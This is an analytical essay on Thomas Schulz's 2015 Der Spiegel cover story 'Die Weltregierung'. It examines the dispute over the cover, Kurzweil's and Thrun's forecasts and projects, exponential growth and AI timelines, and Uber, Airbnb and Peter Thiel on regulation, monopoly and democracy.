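# Thomas Schulz's Der Spiegel cover stories on Silicon Valley's power

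## The 2015 cover story, its argument and the dispute over its cover

In early 2015, the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* used the cover headline "Die Weltregierung" ("The World Government") for a long article by Thomas Schulz, its San Francisco correspondent, about the founders, executives and investors who lead Silicon Valley's technology companies. Schulz argued that a few hundred such people share an ideology and are remaking society to fit it, and that politicians had not yet understood what was happening, let alone responded to it.

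*Der Spiegel* is a Hamburg-based weekly known for investigative reporting. Schulz joined its staff in 2001. According to the author's note in his 2019 book *Zukunftsmedizin*, he reported from New York from 2008 and moved in 2012 to San Francisco, where he built up the magazine's Silicon Valley office. In New York he wrote at length about the financial crisis, according to a Seoul Speakers profile, and the cover story reflects that background by comparing the technologists with the bankers throughout.

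The English version, Schulz's *Tomorrowland* (2015), is dated 4 March 2015. *Domo 4 2015* (2015), the house magazine of the Swiss publisher Ringier, reports that *Der Spiegel* made Saturday its regular publication day at the start of that year, so the German issue probably came out on the Saturday before, 28 February. The English version credits only Schulz, which leaves open whether a colleague contributed to the German one.

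### The argument

Schulz begins with the ride-hailing company Uber and the contempt of its co-founder, Travis Kalanick, for city authorities and their rules. Google, Facebook, Apple, the lodging site Airbnb and the many smaller firms behind them all think the way Uber does, he writes, and each wants the whole world rather than a niche. He considers these aims realistic rather than megalomaniacal, because globalisation and digitalisation have come together in a way he calls unique in economic history. Uber had spread from San Francisco to more than 260 cities in only five years. He also argues that the technology itself improves exponentially, with each advance larger than the last and quicker to arrive, like a snowball that grows into an avalanche.

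Schulz argues that digital technology is transforming society in a way comparable only to nineteenth-century industrialisation, and much faster. Readers in 2015 knew the digital economy mostly through separate news stories, and he lists several: Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Google's use of personal data, newspapers going broke, software taking over jobs, and a messaging service worth €19 billion. He says the real subject is the transformation itself, not any of these stories. The move from handwork to mass production changed far more than the workshops where it began, and he argues that digital technology is likewise changing how people think and live.

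Schulz offers little to back the comparison. His examples are that the iPhone was seven years old and most people had forgotten life without it, that driverless cars no longer amazed anyone, and that algorithms controlled some 70 percent of American share trading. These show how fast things were changing more than how deeply. Schulz was writing in the middle of events, and historians will have to judge whether the change goes as deep as the one that moved whole populations from farms into factories.

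Next comes the claim behind the headline. This transformation, unlike the earlier one, has just a few hundred people driving it. Schulz gives no source for the number and does not explain how he arrived at it. He also half takes the contrast back in the lines that follow, where he grants that factory and oil barons dominated the nineteenth century and that bankers and hedge fund managers came after them. A small, powerful elite is nothing new, then, by his own telling, and the weight of the argument falls on what kind of elite this one is. (There is some strain, too, between the avalanche and the few hundred. If the technology accelerates by its own momentum, it matters less who stands at the top. If particular people are steering, politics has someone to argue with. Schulz needs the second for his conclusion.)

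Schulz says Silicon Valley's leaders stand apart because they are ideologues. Whereas Wall Street wanted money, they want above all to decide how people live, across every sector of the economy. He likens the strength of their belief that technology can improve humanity to religious faith.

Whether the founders believe what they say is the hardest part of the argument to check, because a founder who thinks the product will improve the world and one who only wants to sell it everywhere would do most of the same things. Schulz writes that Airbnb's talk about a fairer economy may well be window dressing, but he says he is certain, on the basis of an interview, that Joe Gebbia, one of the company's founders, means it. A case in which one of these companies gave up serious money for its convictions would be better evidence, and the article has none. The closest example is half a million dollars,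 a small sum for a billionaire, that the investor Peter Thiel donated to a project for cities at sea.

People who are sure that their product will do good have little patience with anyone who delays it. Schulz reports that the Valley's elite regards regulation as not just a hindrance but an anachronism. If a value such as privacy stands in the way, he writes, their message "seems to be" that society must develop new values. The word "seems" matters because he attributes this view to no one by name.

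He calls the resulting politics libertarian. Libertarianism is a political philosophy that wants the greatest individual freedom and the least possible government, and Schulz defines the Valley's outlook in almost those terms, adding a general suspicion of authority. The ancestors he gives it are Noam Chomsky, Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, which is a strange trio. Rand, the novelist, and Hayek, the economist, defended free markets. Chomsky, the linguist, is a libertarian of the socialist kind and has spent decades attacking corporate power. What Schulz seems to want from Chomsky's name is the anti-authoritarian strain, the inheritance of the 1960s, which in his view the Valley has mixed with hard capitalism. (Two British media theorists had named that mix the Californian Ideology twenty years earlier.)

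Schulz reports four encounters to show how such people think, and gives each person a label. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts a "singularity", after which technological change will have irreversibly transformed human life, is the prophet. Sebastian Thrun, the German computer scientist who founded the research laboratory Google X, is the engineer. Thiel is the ideologue and Gebbia the conqueror. Four people are a small sample of a few hundred, and Schulz picked them as "thought leaders", so they are more likely than most executives to have a worldview and to enjoy explaining it. All four are men. Just before introducing them, Schulz remarks that the Valley is a masculine world, where some start-ups hire no women and female founders have more trouble raising money. He asks whether a global vision can be so one-sided, but never returns to the question.

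### "The Circle" and the call for politics

Schulz presents the other side of the case through *The Circle*, a novel by the American writer Dave Eggers about a young woman who takes a job at an internet company that is gradually absorbing everything around it. In Schulz's reading, the company grants people many of their dreams but takes their freedom and what makes them human in exchange. The individual voluntarily disappears into a totalitarian order that has no politics or state, only a company and a compulsion to be happy.

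Schulz has to rely on Eggers's novel for criticism, because hardly anyone in the four encounters disagrees with the men he interviews. The exception is the German president, Joachim Gauck, who told Thrun after a dinner in Berlin that Thrun made him afraid. Fiction can show what a bad outcome would feel like from inside, but it isn't evidence that the outcome is likely, and the article doesn't explain how the Google of 2015 would become the company Eggers describes. Schulz asks whether Eggers is right and leaves the question open.

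Schulz names what he thinks is at stake: the freedom not to be hyper-effective, a right to community, and a right not to do something just because it is possible. He also takes the gains seriously, and counts fewer road deaths and every prevented cancer death as improvements. Because the two sides have to be weighed against each other, he concludes that the questions are political and that politics must lead the debate about the future, which technologists had so far led by default. He argues that only those with clear political guidelines can avoid swinging between euphoria and panic.

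Schulz does not say what the guidelines should contain. He proposes no law or institution, and it is not clear whom he is addressing. He describes the political class as often overstrained and reactionary, with conflicting aims. It wants to protect citizens from the companies' power but also to protect the domestic economy and jobs, while the companies pursue a single aim everywhere. The article ends with the reasons why Barack Obama, the politician best placed to act, would not. Obama had just told the technology site Re/code that "we have owned the Internet", and Schulz writes that the men of Silicon Valley had no stricter regulation to fear from Obama's presidency.

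A magazine reporter can reasonably raise a question and leave the drafting of laws to others. But a call for debate is very hard to disagree with. Thrun also wants a debate, but with more about opportunities and less about fears.

### The picture and the headline

The cover showed Tim Cook of Apple, Kalanick of Uber, Sergey Brin of Google, Marissa Mayer of Yahoo and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. None of them is among the four people Schulz profiles. The article opens with Kalanick and does little more than mention the others on the cover.

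The journalist Andrian Kreye criticised the cover in the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on 27 March 2015. Kreye (2015) described a dinner at the TED conference in Vancouver, where a literary agent had gathered some two dozen guests, among them Mayer, Larry Page of Google and Paul Allen of Microsoft. He wrote that *Der Spiegel* had recently declared circles like this one the new world government. He said people in Vancouver would laugh at the "clumsy, hopefully unintended prejudice" of the picture, which had lined the five up like the villains of an action film. In brackets, he asked whether three Jews, a gay man and a blonde were supposed to be the new world conspiracy.

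The objection takes up only a sentence and a parenthesis in an essay about something else, but history gives it force. The belief that a hidden Jewish group rules the world, or is about to, has a founding document, *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which a Russian newspaper first printed in 1903. This forgery purports to record meetings at which Jewish leaders plan to control all nations, using finance and the press among other tools. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that the forger had copied long passages from an 1864 French political satire that had nothing to do with Jews. The Nazis still used the *Protocols* in their propaganda, and people who know this history still associate "world government" with that belief, especially in Germany.

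There was also a recent precedent, awkward for Kreye because it came from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. In February 2014, when Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp, the paper printed a drawing by Burkhard Mohr of Zuckerberg as an octopus. The Jerusalem Post's *German cartoon of Facebook CEO Zuckerberg sparks anti-Semitism row* (2014) described the creature as long-nosed and devouring the world. The Forward's *Cartoon of Mark Zuckerberg in German Newspaper Dubbed Anti-Semitic* compared the drawing with the caricatures in *Der Stürmer*, Julius Streicher's Nazi-era paper, and reported a protest by the Simon Wiesenthal Center.

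Kreye objects to the grouping and the menace on the *Spiegel* cover, not to the depiction of anyone's face. On this point the picture is easier to defend than the headline, because the five were well-known heads of well-known companies and a cover on this subject could hardly have left most of them out. The headline's phrase "world government" was a choice. Schulz does not use it anywhere in the English version, and it fits his thesis badly, since the people he describes want as little government as they can get. Placed over a threatening row of people, several of them Jewish, the phrase repeats the old pattern, whether or not anyone at the magazine had it in mind.

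The objection mostly fails against the article itself. Schulz never mentions that any of his subjects is Jewish. A conspiracy theory also needs a secret, but his subjects gave him interviews, publish books and essays, and, he writes, openly admit to wanting to shape the world in accordance with their ideas. He explains their power by things anyone can look up, such as global markets, popular products and laws that apply only within national borders. He comes closest to describing a plot when he writes that the leading figures know one another closely and develop and promote a common worldview together, but his basis for this is a cheerful remark by Thrun about knowing Kalanick. Some of his language is less careful. He writes of an "invisible manifesto" to which everyone in the Valley adheres and of companies with "ambitions of taking over the world", and he describes history as a succession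 of small elites trying to control it. A suspicious reader could see a conspiracy theory in this, though it bears little resemblance to the *Protocols*.

The dispute stayed small, with no known readers' letters about the cover and no known reply from *Der Spiegel* to Kreye. Other covers of the magazine caused far more controversy. The Forward's *Did Der Spiegel Run An Anti-Semitic Magazine Cover?* reported that the Central Council of Jews in Germany publicly protested when a history issue on Jewish life in Germany showed two Hasidic Jews from eastern Europe under a line about an "unknown world next door".

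### Two words missing from the article

Kreye and Schulz largely agree on the substance. Kreye also thinks that the digital monopolies treat rights, laws and taxes as annoyances, and he observes that what Californians call European protectionism Europeans call self-defence. Turner (2014), writing from Stanford in the weekly *Die Zeit*, had already found it unsurprising that Germans felt threatened by what looked like another wave of Americanisation. Kreye calls the Valley's way of thinking techno-solutionism, a term absent from Schulz's English text, which means the belief that every social problem has a technical fix. The critic Evgeny Morozov calls it "solutionism" and means it as a reproach.

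Schulz also never uses the word "transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. He describes both attitudes at length, the first chiefly in Thrun and the second in Kurzweil, who hopes to stay alive until medicine can extend life indefinitely. He presents both, together with the libertarian politics, as a single faith.

Kreye separates two parts of that faith. He writes that looking for a technical solution to everything is essentially scientific thinking, which has mostly advanced humankind, but that nobody has tested its recent fusion with libertarianism and anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state altogether. This distinction is useful for reading Schulz's four portraits, because someone can regard ageing as an engineering problem and still want a strong state to pay for the research and police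 it. Kurzweil, as Schulz presents him, says nothing about government. Thiel says the most about it, but he also complains that the Valley's technical dreams have become too small.

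## Kurzweil and Thrun on artificial intelligence, longer life and technical fixes

Ray Kurzweil told Schulz that by 2029 computers will be able to do everything humans can, only better. Kurzweil, then 67 and a director of engineering at Google, had long held to that date. He says in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* that he first gave it in 1999, and that experts at a Stanford conference on the forecast thought it would more likely take 100 years. He expects the singularity in 2045, a date Schulz leaves out. Schulz describes the singularity as a chain reaction in which technologies speed one another up until science fiction becomes ordinary life, and writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley believes in it in some form.

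Schulz cites Kurzweil's record of predictions as evidence that he is worth listening to. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat humans at chess within eight years, and one did in 1997. Schulz also counts his prediction of "cybernetic chauffeurs" as having come true, but when Fortune (2017) asked Kurzweil for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. He also told the magazine that 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct, though he graded them himself.

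### Thirty doublings

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with the example of walking. Thirty ordinary steps cover 30 metres, while thirty steps that double in length each time cover a billion. His figure is right, since steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 metres and so on add up to 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 billion. That is enough to reach the moon, return, and go most of the way there again. After twenty steps the walker has gone only about 1,050 kilometres, a thousandth of the total, and the thirtieth step alone covers half the total distance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that each doubling brings as much growth as the entire history before it. This is why people tend to notice such growth late.

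Schulz's other figure is wrong by a factor of ten, at least on his own terms. He gives Moore's law as a doubling of chip power roughly every two years, and then writes that a processor from 2014 is 32 million times as powerful as Intel's first chip, from 1971. Forty-three years contain 21.5 doublings at that rate, which makes about 3 million. To reach 32 million takes nearly 25 doublings, or one every 21 months. (At 18 months, which people also quote as Moore's law, the answer would be about 430 million.)

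The size of the increase also depends on what "powerful" means. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's 1971 chip, the 4004, had about 2,250, and large processors of 2014 had between 1.4 and 4.3 billion. That is growth of between 600,000-fold and 1.9 million-fold, a little less than the 3 million-fold the law predicts. Performance grew far less by Intel's own measure. *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016), a conference paper by an Intel executive, compares the 4004 with a Core i5 and reports a 3,500-fold improvement, or one doubling about every 3.7 years. An Intel text reposted on TechPowerUp claims more than 350,000-fold for an older Core chip, so the company evidently had more than one way of measuring. All of these figures are far below Schulz's 32 million.

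### Why a doubling can stop

The more serious problem is with using the past to predict the future. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts with a quantity *A* that grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate of *kA*, which gives an exponential. If there is a ceiling *K*, the rate becomes *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*), and the curve bends into an S. When *A* is at one percent of the ceiling, the two rates differ by one percent, which is too little to notice in real data. At half the ceiling, growth is half the exponential rate. Someone who has seen only the early part of the curve can't tell whether it is an exponential or an S.

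Forecasters who expect a trend to slow can be as wrong as those who expect it to continue, and AI itself is an example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same measurements, and the curve had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. They said the data alone could not rule out either exponential growth or an S-curve. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so theirs left little room for further growth, and new models soon exceeded it. Cotra guessed in January 2026 that the best model would manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. By early March one was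 already at about 12 hours (margin of error 5 to 66), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative.

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil grants that every single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he argues that another takes over and the overall trend continues. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. His argument fits this history well, and Ge and colleagues prove a version of it, showing that several S-curves multiplied together look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. But the argument can't show that the next one will arrive.

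Moore's law took a great deal of deliberate work to sustain. Lashinsky (2015) reports in *Intel celebrates Moore's Law… with Gordon Moore* that Moore, at a party for the law's fiftieth birthday, called it an economic observation as much as a scientific one. The Daily Astorian's *Moore's law turns 50* quotes him as saying the same evening, "No exponential like this goes on forever." Two months later, the technology reporter John Markoff thought the end had come. In *The Next Wave* (Markoff, 2015), he said that the price of a transistor had not fallen for two years, that the Valley's whole belief system rested on that fall, and that machines had made no breakthroughs in planning and thinking. The great advances in AI came afterward. Companies bought far more chips, as well as better ones, and found better ways of training AI on them, so Kurzweil's conclusion held up even where Moore's law faltered.

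Exponential growth doesn't produce a singularity, at least in the mathematical sense, because its value is finite on every date. To reach infinity on a particular date, a quantity has to grow faster than in proportion to its size. If a quantity *A* grows at the rate *kA*², for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the time of the first. Kurzweil's chain reaction sounds like this, but his thirty steps are not an example of it. Ord adds that AI that builds better AI would behave this way only if the time needed to build each new generation shrank towards zero, and that something would probably stop the real process before then.

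### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

With three years to go, the forecast looks far better than it did in 2015. Kurzweil has not changed it. "I still predict 2029", he said in a podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. Others now expect the decisive step sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

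AI has advanced furthest in software and mathematics. AI systems now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems open for decades. In both fields a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for success. Work that depends on judgment is harder to train for. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

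"Everything that humans can" includes work with the hands. At a robotics contest Markoff covered, most of the robots failed to open a door, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks advised anyone worried about the Terminator to keep their doors closed. Robots have improved a lot since, but they remain well behind AI that works only on a computer. Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on which version of his forecast is used. On the radio programme Science Friday, his prediction for 2029 was that AI would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. That is a much lower bar than the one in Schulz's article.

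Kurzweil's reasoning has held up less well than his predicted date. He told WNYC Studios that by 2029 "we'll have finished the reverse engineering of the human brain", but nobody is close to doing that. Developers built the AI of 2026 by training very large networks on text and other data, without having to understand the brain first.

### Staying alive until the cure

Schulz reports that Kurzweil takes 150 pills a day and injects himself with more supplements to try to live until medicine can keep him alive indefinitely. Schulz finds him as spry as a 35-year-old. The economist John Quiggin was less impressed in a 2005 review, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He noted that Kurzweil claimed a biological age of 40 but looked to be in his early fifties on the dust jacket.

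Kurzweil's plan has three stages, which he calls bridges. He explained them to Brinzanik and Hülswitt (2010) in *Das Versprechen ewigen Lebens*, an essay on *Der Spiegel*'s website. In the first, present knowledge, including pills, keeps people of his generation in good shape for another fifteen years. In the second, biotechnology reprograms the body's chemistry, and in the third, tiny robots in the body make it possible to live for ever. Kurzweil did complete the first stage, since he was still giving interviews in 2026. But many people reach their late seventies without 150 pills, and his case alone, with no comparison group, can't show what effect the pills had.

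Kurzweil now expects "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, meaning that medicine would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. According to Brinzanik and Hülswitt, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about 2.5 years per decade for 160 years. That is six hours a day, while escape velocity requires at least twenty-four. The rise was also steady, and his prediction depends on it accelerating. He believes that medicine has become an information science and must therefore improve exponentially. Schulz, in the same spirit, asks what it means for medicine that sequencing a human genome costs only 1,000 dollars. That cost fell from hundreds of millions of dollars, but life expectancy did not rise at anything like the same pace, because repairing an ageing body is a very different task from reading a genome.

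The scientists in the 2010 essay were not hostile to the general idea. One of them, the ageing researcher David Gems, thought a drug to slow ageing was likely in the fairly near future, but all of them thought eternal life on earth unlikely. No trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in humans, and the first date Kurzweil predicted is three years away.

### Thrun's list of twenty

Kurzweil and a few partners founded Singularity University, with seed money from Google, to teach managers to stop thinking linearly. Its students learn to aim for a company that reaches a billion people within ten years, a target that doesn't measure whether those people are better off. The school's chairman, Peter Diamandis, also told Schulz that in ten years 40 percent of the 500 largest companies would "no longer play a role". Ten years have now passed, but the forecast can't be checked because he never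 said what playing a role meant.

Sebastian Thrun chooses his projects differently. He once listed 20 areas in which he could change people's lives, and from time to time he goes through the list and considers what he would have to invent for each. This is a clear case of techno-solutionism, because he assumes the remedy is an invention before he has looked at the problem.

Road safety was at the top of the list. Thrun says that 1.2 million people a year die because of driver error, and Schulz writes that the driverless car "has taken care of that item, leaving 19 more". The figure is roughly the World Health Organization's estimate of road deaths from all causes. More importantly, Schulz treats the problem as solved once the invention exists, even if people are still dying. The organization's estimate for 2021 was still 1.19 million deaths, more than nine in ten of them in poor and middle-income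 countries, where hardly anyone will be riding in a robot taxi soon. Existing measures such as lower speed limits, safer junctions and helmets would save many of those lives.

Yet the self-driving car is the best argument for Thrun's way of working. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by 2025 was selling rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. This took longer than Schulz's readers would have expected, since he wrote in 2015 that the car was already indistinguishable from a human driver in busy traffic. But Waymo's crash comparisons show far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause in the same places, an improvement that decades of appeals to drive carefully never achieved.

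A group at Google X also worked on cancer. It concluded that "all you have to do" is detect the disease extremely early, when surgeons can still remove it easily. The group experimented with a shower camera that would scan for skin cancer every day, and with nanoparticles that would find cancer cells in the blood. Neither is known to have become a product. Google's researchers had more success with software that reads mammograms, which in a 2020 study did at least as well as radiologists at finding breast cancer. Early detection was a sensible thing to work on, but it does not always save lives on its own. After South Korea began screening widely for thyroid cancer, the rate of diagnosis rose to fifteen times its 1993 level by 2011, while deaths hardly changed. Doctors were finding, and often removing, tumours that would never have hurt anyone.

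By 2015 Thrun was spending most of his time on education, through his online-course company Udacity. He saw technological change as one cause of growing inequality and wanted to respond with cheap lifelong learning. Udacity's goal was to produce 1,000 graduates a day, though Thrun said he did not know when or how it would get there. San José State University had already suspended a trial of Udacity courses in 2013, after more than half of the students failed their final exams. Many of them needed help and encouragement more than access to lectures. Udacity turned to paid vocational courses, mostly in technology, and there is no sign that it ever came near its goal. The consulting firm Accenture bought it in 2024.

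Of these three projects, one works, one produced nothing directly, and one continues in a more modest form. That is a good result for projects people call impossible. *Watching America's Silicon Valley* (2014), a translated press commentary, conceded that the Valley's engineers had until then seldom worked against the public interest. Even Quiggin, who thinks little of Kurzweil's promises, measures medical progress against penicillin and the contraceptive pill, both technical fixes. Such fixes work best where the problem is technical, as driving largely is, and less well where it depends on what people want or can manage.

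Technical answers are also tempting because they are convenient. In *Mozorov*, a mailing-list post, Stalder (2016) gave the example of mass surveillance, which governments kept proposing after terrorist attacks. A *Spiegel* columnist had found that the police already knew all 15 of the identified attackers in recent cases. Stalder thought a push-button solution appealed because it was cheap and needed little labour, whereas watching suspects takes many police officers. Thrun was also the only person who had a say in the items on his list, whatever their merits.

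### Jobs, fear and control

Thrun is less cheerful about work. He says that one person in the right system is now as efficient as 100 people were a short time ago, and that software will irreversibly replace more and more jobs. He doesn't expect machines to replace everyone, but he expects them to replace enough people that society should rethink how it studies, works and governs itself. He was selling retraining, so he had a commercial interest in this prediction, though that doesn't make it wrong. Markoff doubted that it would happen so fast. He said rich countries were ageing and might soon be short of workers, and recalled the psychologist Daniel Kahneman telling him that in China the robots would come "just in time". Mass unemployment has not arrived since, but Thrun gave no date, and the AI of 2026 can do far more office work than anything he was describing.

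Thrun is typically reluctant to give dates. He tells Schulz that he doesn't believe in precise forecasts and that the singularity "is already here", as a process taking place now. It is hard to see what could prove this false, whereas Kurzweil's forecast can be checked in 2029.

President Gauck made his remark that Thrun frightened him after Thrun had presented Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, as artificial intelligence that could augment the brain. Thrun said he understood the fear and its historical background, which Schulz doesn't explain. Gauck had been a pastor in East Germany and later ran the archive of the Stasi, its secret police, so he may have seen a camera on everyone's face differently from an engineer. Many people had found the glasses creepy, and Google had stopped selling them to consumers weeks before the article appeared, without any parliament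 having to act.

Gauck was afraid of what people might do with the technology, and Schulz fears the power of those who own it. Schulz never asks whether AI itself could escape human control, though he has just reported a forecast that computers will be better than humans at everything within 14 years. The idea was in the news. Elon Musk had called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, Stephen Hawking had said in December that it could end the human race, and Bill Gates had joined them in January. Many experienced reporters didn't take this seriously, including Markoff, who said "I simply don't see it" when he mentioned all three men that July.

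Kurzweil now calmly describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is less relaxed. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports him as saying in December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a term with no agreed threshold, and that governments will have to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Altman, a successor to the technologists in Schulz's stories, is thus asking for regulation, which they considered an anachronism.

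## Uber, Thiel and Airbnb on rules, monopoly and government

In December 2014 investors valued Uber at $41 billion, not much less than Deutsche Bank was worth. That same month the company began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, although the city did not allow it. The head of the local transport bureau said Uber's people apparently believed they were gods. Schulz writes that Uber ignored court orders in Germany.

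Sebastian Thrun told Schulz that if Travis Kalanick had gone "just a bit slower", he would have had no chance, "because of all the laws he is breaking". A company that starts before officials have decided how to classify it gains riders who like the service and drivers who need the income. By the time the city acts, thousands of people oppose a ban, and changing the law is easier than enforcing it. This is roughly what happened in Portland, where the city sued, Uber paused after two weeks, and the council let it back in on trial in April 2015. Speed was not Uber's only tactic, though. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball in Portland, which identified probable city inspectors among its users and showed them cars that did not exist.

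"Rules are made to cement existing structures", Thrun said, and taxis support his point. New York limited the number of cabs by requiring each to have a medallion, which cost around $1 million in 2014 and made no one safer. But taxi codes also require insurance and checks on drivers, and a company that bypasses the whole code avoids those requirements too. Thrun also complained that everything happens globally while laws are local, which fits a search engine better than a taxi ride, since a ride usually starts and ends in the same city.

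When Schulz wrote, Uber was defying some governments but already courting others. The previous August, it had hired David Plouffe, who ran Obama's 2008 campaign. In January, Kalanick told an audience in Munich that he wanted a partnership with European cities, according to Spiegel Online's *Uber-Chief Kalanick promises on DLD-Conference 50,000 new jobs* (2015).

### Airbnb and the European court

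Airbnb also broke municipal rules, but Schulz says it generally sought consensus, "at least for now". It worked with Portland on a joint project and collected lodging taxes in San Francisco. Schulz thinks Airbnb differs from Uber because each company reflects its founders' character. Their different businesses may explain as much, because taxi drivers notice a new competitor immediately, while paying guests in spare rooms are hard to see. Cities also have a reason to keep a company that collects taxes for them.

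Joe Gebbia's aims were as large as Kalanick's. Airbnb had more than a million places to stay in 190 countries, and he wanted it to supply excursions, rental cars and food as well, "everywhere on the planet". His co-founder Brian Chesky shared Kalanick's dislike of rules. *In the Valley of Lies* (Scholz, 2015) quotes a tweet Chesky sent two weeks before the cover story, in which he joked that Gandhi would not have got far on the Salt March if the government had required 30-day stays. He was mocking New York's limits on short lets, which were meant to keep flats available for tenants. Airbnb's good relations with San Francisco, which Schulz had qualified with "at least for now", didn't last. Later in 2015 the company spent about $8 million to defeat a ballot measure that would have tightened the city's limits, and in 2016 it sued the city over fines for unregistered listings.

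Peter Thiel explained such fights to Schulz by arguing that software, the world of "bits", has advanced quickly because few rules constrain it, while heavy regulation has slowed the world of "atoms", such as medicine and transport. Uber and Airbnb used software to sell rides and lodging, and the European Court of Justice had to decide whether each was legally an online service. This mattered because EU law protects online services from many national licensing rules but leaves local transport to the member states.

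In December 2017 the court ruled that Uber's service with private drivers was a transport service, not just a way of introducing drivers to riders. Uber set the maximum fare, took the payment and could exclude drivers, who would not have been in the business without the app. Two years later the court ruled that Airbnb was an online service, because hosts set their own prices and had other ways to find guests, and that France could not enforce its estate agents' licence against the company. In 2020, however, the court allowed cities short of housing to require permits from the hosts.

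Local law turned out to be stronger than Thrun thought. Two weeks after the English version of the cover story appeared, a Frankfurt court banned Uber's private-driver service throughout Germany, and Uber later grew there by working with licensed hire-car firms. In 2023, New York began to enforce a registration law that removed most of Airbnb's short lets. In California, the legislature passed a law that would have made many drivers employees. Even five years earlier, Uber would have broken such a rule, but this time it and similar companies wrote a ballot measure exempting themselves and spent some $200 million on it. Voters approved the measure in 2020.

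### Creative monopoly

Thiel advises founders to find a market they can dominate, build a monopoly and keep it for as long as possible. He defends this with the idea of a creative monopoly, a company that dominates a market because it made something new, and he considers such companies good for everyone. In his book *Zero to One*, he argues that competition leaves nobody with a profit.

When many firms sell the same thing, they undercut each other until prices barely cover costs. In 2012, US airlines earned 37 cents per passenger on an average one-way fare of $178, or about 0.2 percent. Google kept 21 percent of its revenue, about 100 times the airlines' share. The airlines kept almost none of the value they created for passengers. Thiel thinks only a firm with money to spare can plan for the long term or treat its staff well.

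Economists have long accepted part of this argument. Patents exist because a temporary monopoly can be a fair reward for an invention. Thiel's advice to keep the monopoly is harder to defend, because a company can do that by inventing more or by keeping competitors out, and his defence covers only inventing. Google, his own example, has been both a creative monopolist and an illegal one. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying browser makers and phone companies to make it the default. It spent more than $26 billion on such payments in 2021 alone. The judge also thought Google's search engine was the best available.

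The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main obligations took effect in March 2024, applies to "gatekeepers" regardless of how they became dominant. Companies qualify chiefly by size, with a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly EU turnover of €7.5 billion, together with 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business customers. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of rivals, for instance, and must let users install other companies' app stores. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta, Facebook's parent company, €200 million under the act. Paris Marx, a technology critic whom Nguyen interviewed for *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley* (2025), called the act an important step but wanted governments to be able to ban companies that refuse to comply.

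Schulz's article called for this kind of rule but did not describe one. The Commission's first list of gatekeepers included Google's parent company, Apple and Meta, but not Uber or Airbnb.

### Thiel's essay on democracy

Schulz quotes Thiel's claim that "we are in a deadly race between politics and technology". The line comes from *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay in Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank. The English version of the cover story leaves out the essay's best-known sentence, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

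Thiel had come to think that voters would never choose free markets. He blamed the financial crisis on too much debt and on government guarantees, and thought the public response was more of both. He considered the 1920s the last decade in which anyone could be optimistic about American politics. Since then, he wrote, the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, two groups that libertarians find hard to win over, had turned "capitalist democracy" into a contradiction. He concluded that if the majority would always vote against freedom, libertarians had to escape politics altogether. He considered three places to go. The internet was available, but the escape it offered might be imaginary. Space was out of reach until after 2050. That left floating settlements on the ocean, which he thought were a realistic risk.

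After readers protested, Thiel added a note calling it absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote or that taking it away would solve any political problem. He did not think any class of people should be disenfranchised, but he still had little hope that voting would make things better.

Thiel's argument largely depends on what he means by freedom. If he means low taxes and free markets, a majority that votes for a welfare state reduces freedom by definition. Anyone who thinks freedom includes a say in making the laws will reach a different conclusion from the same facts. His historical argument is also weak, because the United States remained the world's leading capitalist economy for the century after it gave women the vote in 1920.

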